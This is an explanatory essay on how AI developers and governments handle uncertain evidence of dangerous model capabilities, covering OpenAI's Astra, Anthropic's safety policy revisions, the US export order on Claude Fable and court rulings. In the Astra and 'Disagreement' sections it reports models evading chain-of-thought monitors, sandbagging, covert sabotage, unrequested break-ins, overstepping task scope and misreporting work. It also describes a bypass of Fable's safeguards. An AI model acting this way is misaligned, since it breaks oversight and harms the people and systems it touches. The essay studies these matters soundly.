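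A rule that requires stronger safeguards whenever a dangerous capability can't be ruled out gives the developer little reason to find out whether the model has that capability. Anthropic observed that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. The company could release Opus 4 without waiting for an answer by accepting the stronger safeguards. That is a reasonable use of the rule as long as the safeguards work. But biologists whose questions the classifiers wrongly blocked had no date by which anyone would reconsider the decision, much like the makers of avoparcin after the EU's ban.

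Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to determine that the model did not need ASL-4, and it said that Opus 4 did not. A developer that is unsure whether a model needs the next level of safeguards can apply them without settling the question, but only if those safeguards are available.

### Rules that change before they apply

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking a promise from 2023. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give warning of the next level. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, less than two months before the release. Its policy described the higher capability thresholds but not the warning tests.

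Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the whole system in October 2024, and that it could not change its commitments at will because its board of directors had to approve changes. According to the changelog, one reason for the March revision was that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so it made more sense for Anthropic to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards.

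According to the changelog, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that catastrophe was much more likely to come from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers than from theft of the weights by one of the few employees able to steal them.

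That may well be correct, and "quietly" is a little unfair because Anthropic published both changes. The timing is still a problem. When a company relaxes a requirement days before having to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company learned something about the danger or found the requirement too hard. Setting a harm limit after seeing the confidence interval creates the same doubt.

### OpenAI's precautionary designations

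OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. It released both with additional safeguards.

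The same problem arose with Astra one level higher, at Critical. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models even during development, so when the company declared that it could not rule out Critical, it had to interrupt its own work as well as postpone a product.

OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August 2026, based on tests from the previous few days, and announced it the next day. It said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. According to Mint, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

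Part of the slowdown had another cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. Astra was not involved, but the breach showed that OpenAI's research environments could leak. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several separate pauses:

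| What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Workload by workload, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules | As each workload moved to a more secure environment |

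Only the last of these followed directly from the finding about Astra. On 18 August, many of the workloads in that row were still paused. OpenAI had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools. This monitoring included a small rule-out trigger of its own, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if the system raised its most serious alert and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

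### From "cannot rule out" to release

In August, OpenAI collected evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write exploits for known flaws. This was weak evidence because Astra might have seen the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

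On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, whereas before it had only been unable to rule the danger out. This was still a judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the published examples concern only a few.

Two days later, OpenAI began to release the model, which it had held back when it knew only that the model might be dangerous. The finding that Astra was dangerous did not add to what the framework required, because OpenAI was already treating the model as Critical in August. The safeguards had changed since then, and OpenAI judged that they now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

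OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests. On its set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone would have a better than even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, which include classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and monitors that can stop the model in the middle of a task. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to widen access later for people who defend systems.

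The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, with a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI says these results come mainly from tests where it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall.

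In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on what the model writes in its reasoning, some of the difference may reflect better concealment, which METR feared from future models. The test with the surrounding systems is stronger evidence because it measures what the model did, though Astra may have recognised the trap.

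OpenAI had good reasons to restrict Astra in August and could explain why it later relaxed some of the restrictions. Its claim that the safeguards are sufficient is harder to assess. Under a rule-out trigger, which requires safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, the question becomes whether the safeguards work, and the evidence on that can be just as inconclusive as the evidence on whether the model is dangerous.

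### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced much less uncertainty a few weeks later, when it said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and what users had authorised, or for how it reported on its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

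In this case the tests gave a bad result, so OpenAI did not need a margin or a burden of proof to decide what to do. Even a rule that requires proof of a problem before stopping a release would have stopped this one. Jain did describe a trade-off. A model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle stays within its instructions but is lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors. How much overstepping to tolerate in exchange for persistence is a value judgement, and OpenAI decided to stop the release.

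### Anthropic's new policy

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can respond with stronger safeguards only if it has them. If it does not, a rule-out trigger requires it to stop. Anthropic's old policy implied that it would pause development or deployment in that case. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies this.

Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, it will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and set safety goals that are public but not binding. Protection against the best-equipped attackers is now mostly a recommendation for the whole industry.

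The argument for the change is that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

A lone pause makes the world less safe only if it increases the risk from rivals' models by more than the risk it removes. Suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and its rivals' models carry 4% between them. Pausing would remove roughly one point, so it would do harm overall only if it raised the rivals' risk above about 5%. Anthropic gives reasons to expect some increase but does not estimate its size. If its own model carried a 5% risk, the rivals' risk would have to rise by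 more than five points. The argument against pausing alone is therefore weakest when Anthropic's own model is most dangerous, which is when people would most want the company to pause.

Anthropic's worry also applies better to long pauses than to short ones. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical, and it would be hard to argue that it lost its place among the leading developers in those weeks. The worry would be much more serious if building the necessary safeguards took two years.

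Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, under two conditions. If there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. It admits that it will often have too little information to know whether either condition holds.

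Under the old rule, uncertainty about the model led by default to stronger safeguards or a pause, but the new conditions release Anthropic from its duty to delay when it is uncertain about its competitors. Each company can find some uncertainty about the others, so an industry with such policies might never pause, even if every company would prefer to. DeepSeek's tiers for publishing weights have a similar weakness because they depend on what rivals have already released.

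Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, first reacted badly to the change but later saw it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal that something was wrong. A report in which Anthropic judges the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without adopting Anthropic's new reports.

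But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could be extremely expensive. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause alone, and that the company is responsible for this.

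The point about honesty is good and applies to every rule-out trigger. The more serious a finding's consequences for the developer, the more tempted the developer is to decide that the evidence rules the danger out. Anthropic has reduced the temptation by reducing the consequences, but they were also what made the trigger worth having. If an outside body decided whether a model had reached the threshold, that would deal with the temptation without weakening the rule. Williams and Freund make the related argument that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

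### One threshold reached, a higher one not

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 have become less confident as its models have improved. In June 2026, it released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this judgement much less clear than before. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. On 1 September, it drew the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 and acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2.

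Anthropic accepts that the CB-1 danger is there and applies the safeguards. Its best judgement is that the CB-2 danger is not there yet. In May 2025, it would have treated "probably not, but we are unsure" as a reason to apply the higher standard, but it now carries on as before. Even if it found that a model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would be committed only to extending its existing kind of protection to more uses, studying the most likely threats and sharing what it learned with policymakers. It recommends that the industry as a whole go much further.

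The threshold has also changed. Version 3.0 covered significant help to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the test to whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called this a clarification. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because it assumes that a lack of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. He seems right that the change is a revision, and the policy also calls it one. A model that helped a competent team without replacing such specialists could have met the old threshold but not the new one.

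*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but is more critical of how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The judgement relies heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated RNA design test, Mythos 5.1 could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while the people it was compared with had two or three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Their greatest concern is that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of this risk, although it had given outsiders a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks.

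### Judges in their own case

Anthropic and OpenAI both have clear internal rules on who decides whether to go ahead with a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report. Both companies' rules settle only who decides inside the company, and the people who approve a release work for or oversee a business that profits from it.

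Developers who say they cannot rule out a dangerous capability are often describing the evidence accurately, and they deserve credit for saying so publicly when they could have said nothing. They usually explain less fully why their safeguards are enough. In 2025, Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid giving anyone ideas. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the classifiers cover the right things.

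Outsiders can do little to challenge evidence they cannot see. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, and people at Anthropic or its trust decide whether both conditions are met. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request such a review itself and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, because someone other than management can now start the process. OpenAI has updated Astra's system card since the release, and on 22 September it added results from revised alignment tests. Such corrections are useful, but OpenAI decides when to make them.

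Commercial interest can also explain precautionary designations. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month, safeguards would cost $5 million a month, and finding out whether it needs them would take three months. Waiting for the answer would cost $300 million in lost sales, so a sensible business would call the model possibly dangerous, add the safeguards and start selling. This doesn't make the decision wrong, since the public also gets the safeguards, but it makes such designations weak evidence of how a company will behave when caution is expensive. OpenAI's pauses in August and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence, because the company gave up something it wanted.

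### Disagreement inside the companies

By November 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that safeguards would be enough for their next models, according to an Axios report summarised by Business Standard. They were asking whether the companies' most advanced internal models could be released safely at all. Some favoured restricting access, and others questioned whether to keep training more capable models before better safety methods existed. Axios' sources said some internal models showed signs of concealing their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors.

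These accounts are anonymous and describe models that outsiders cannot examine, but they fit what OpenAI had already published about Astra. If monitors become less reliable as models improve, a developer that cannot rule out a danger will not be able to solve the problem by adding monitoring, and will again have to choose between stopping and accepting the risk.

Meanwhile, in a broader dispute, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, insisted that people must stay in control of AI development and criticised Anthropic as too willing to hand decisions to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accusation "absurd" on 25 November. He said he opposed letting AI govern people but supported giving it more autonomy in particular tasks, such as driving and drug discovery. He also named areas that might need limits, including systems that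 help build their own successors, and accused his rivals of praising human control while selling products that automate more and more work.

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models, and Altman endorsed the idea. But their two companies cannot impose a common limit on the others. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models.

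## How governments restrict AI models on contested evidence

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 after deciding for itself that they were safe enough. Three days later, the US government barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first time the US was known to have used export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad, against a particular frontier model.

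### Eighteen days in June

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Early on 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. Both accounts could be true, since officials who thought the matter was urgent may have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

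A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night.

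On 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos again. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public began to get Fable back the next day.

### What the bypass showed

The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. They disagreed about how much harm this made possible.

A White House official said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis,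 he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The government claimed to have enough evidence to act but did not make that evidence public.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then tested weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write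 the same exploit demonstration.

Several outsiders commented on the danger, but none is reported to have rerun this comparison. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, reviewed the report that Anthropic shared, but not that she reran its tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong", but that finding concerns the safeguards, not what weaker models can do. If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable already had when the department restricted it.

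Anthropic's comparison could also be correct without settling how dangerous the bypass was. If weaker models can reproduce a demonstration, the demonstration was not very dangerous, but someone who used the same bypass on harder targets might have got more out of Fable. Anthropic replies that the bypass reached only requests that its filters block as an extra precaution, and that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is good evidence about the safeguards as a whole, but weaker evidence about how much a determined attacker could have done with this bypass.

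Suspending a model prevents an attack only if the attacker could not succeed with another model. Suppose the suspension does 1 unit of harm and the attack would do 100, so the suspension is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack. If officials think there is a 10% chance that someone will bypass the model's safeguards to carry out such an attack, the suspension is justified as long as no other model would serve the attacker as well. But if 19 in 20 of those attackers would succeed just as well with a model that is still online, the suspension has only a 0.5% chance of preventing the attack, which is too low to justify it.

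### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect at once and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many companies build its models into their own products, so a request may come from a customer's software with no sign of who typed it. Anthropic could therefore comply quickly only by switching both models off for everyone.

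The order is hard to call proportionate. One of the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country and also affected Americans. It was also too narrow in one respect, because its wording would have let an American criminal keep using Fable.

Officials may have intended Americans to lose access too, since they had first asked Anthropic to take the model down altogether. Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to take a product off the American market, so a rule about foreigners may have been the quickest legal way to get the same result. If so, the department should have justified a complete shutdown, which is a much bigger step than a limit on exports.

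The government could have taken milder measures, such as setting a deadline for Anthropic to block the bypass, or having it send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it did. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes the order as a "blunt instrument" used in haste, and attributes it partly to personality clashes. In the government's defence, narrower measures take longer to design and depend on the company's cooperation, which officials thought they did not have.

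The shutdown of Mythos is the hardest part to justify. Its users were a small number of vetted organisations that already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. For two weeks, the shutdown kept them from using Mythos to find and repair security flaws.

### The terms of the return

The letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes the final paragraph, in which the department reserves the right to reinstate the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition hardly limits the department, since circumstances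 always change. The analysis also points out that the letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the commitments' detailed terms remain undisclosed.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that, by Anthropic's account, can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The new filter would therefore inconvenience honest users and protect almost nobody, unless Fable adds something that the comparison missed.

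The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. With a scale like this, the two sides could have argued in June about whether the bypass scored high enough to justify a shutdown. But the companies are writing a scale that would apply to their own models, so a government should set its own threshold for acting.

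### Authority, reasons and correction

The government may have had the authority to issue the order, though this was doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Before the government had confirmed its legal basis, Lawfare thought the order had a legal framework that was at least plausible on its face. The law firm Mayer Brown adds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gives some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

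The main legal difficulty is whether someone who types a question into a model and gets an answer has received an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside export control. Congress is considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has not released the technology to Fable's users, because they never see its weights or source code. The department could respond that a rival can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. The essay argues that this response would probably fail, because the rules do not treat ordinary software as released when someone could copy it only with great effort.

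The best argument for the government's silence is that it had to act quickly and could not explain itself without telling criminals about the bypass. The government could also argue that a mistaken suspension only interrupts access for a few weeks, while a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid might kill people. This is a strong argument for acting first and explaining later. It also justifies keeping the method from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had to repair the safeguards.

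Secrecy also doesn't explain why the department never published its standard of evidence. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same capability, and what would lead him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). He could have answered all three questions without describing the bypass. Anthropic warned that if any narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell whether a narrow bypass was enough.

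The order was open to correction in that the government lifted it after 18 days, much sooner than the EU reconsidered its ban on avoparcin. But it had no end date and did not specify what evidence would end it. Anthropic got its models back through negotiation. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, an "attitude fix" might be enough. A company should not have to please officials to have a factual mistake corrected, especially when it is already fighting them in court over something else.

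Independent checks were also weak. Kessler confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web (2026)), and the department withdrew the controls a week later. A measure this short can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the government may be able to repeat it without having to show it was lawful.

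The order has already put pressure on companies to join a scheme that was meant to be voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up the scheme, under which companies show new models to the government before release, and had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

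A suspension of a few days would be fairly easy to defend, given what officials said they believed. Once they had reviewed the evidence with Anthropic, they could have published a summary that left out the method. They lifted the order without publishing one, so the public still cannot tell whether the government prevented an attack or made a mistake.

### The procedure in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets officials take a general-purpose model off the market, but it sets out steps with different triggers. The European Commission acts through its AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel of independent experts.

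| Step | Trigger in the Act | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The panel has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" | The AI Office may look into the matter |
| Evaluation | The provider's information is insufficient to check compliance, or the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office may test the model and demand access to it |
| Mitigation | An evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | The Commission may require safeguards |
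| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission may limit the model or take it off the market |

Amazon's report could probably have supported an alert, since the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. Requiring new safeguards based on the report alone would have been much harder, because the AI Office would first have had to evaluate the model. Testing Fable and weaker models on the same tasks during that evaluation could have answered the question that the American episode left unresolved.

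The EU AI Act requires a serious and substantiated concern before the Commission can demand safeguards, but it does not repeat this condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, even though these are the most drastic measures. European courts would presumably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A legislature copying the Act should still state the condition explicitly for withdrawals and recalls.

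Providers have procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond beforehand. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This exception would have allowed a shutdown as fast as the American one. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Mythos began to return, so even a full hearing need not take much longer than the negotiations in Washington.

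The Commission may also make a provider's commitments binding by a formal decision, which the provider can challenge in court. A provider that ignores a required measure can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers began to apply only on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them against Fable in June. By December, they had applied for four months, which is too short to show whether the Commission can follow the procedure under the kind of pressure officials in Washington felt. European users had lost Fable under an American order that the EU had no say in.

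### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court over an earlier restriction when the export order arrived. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating the company a supply-chain risk, telling all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barring defence contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

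On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction against the first designation. Courts normally grant one only if the claimant is likely to win, and Lin had already suggested that the label punished Anthropic. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation but sped up the case. It acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but thought the government had more to lose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side. They weighed this against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

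Both courts had to rule while an important fact was in dispute. In March, a government lawyer told Lin that Anthropic might manipulate its software so that it would not work as the military expected (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

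The final rulings also differed. On 27 August, Lin called the government's record "slim", found the first designation unlawful and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, and made her injunction permanent. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the statute in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent, and asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on two incidents, in which Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and Anthropic said that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break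 its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost any AI supplier fits that description, so the ruling gives the government wide discretion over which to exclude. The Pentagon also skipped steps that the statute requires before an exclusion, but the judges held that this made no difference (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). That conclusion is worrying because a company needs those steps most when it disputes the government's facts.

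By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Lin's injunction still blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can order its contractors to remove Claude from their work.
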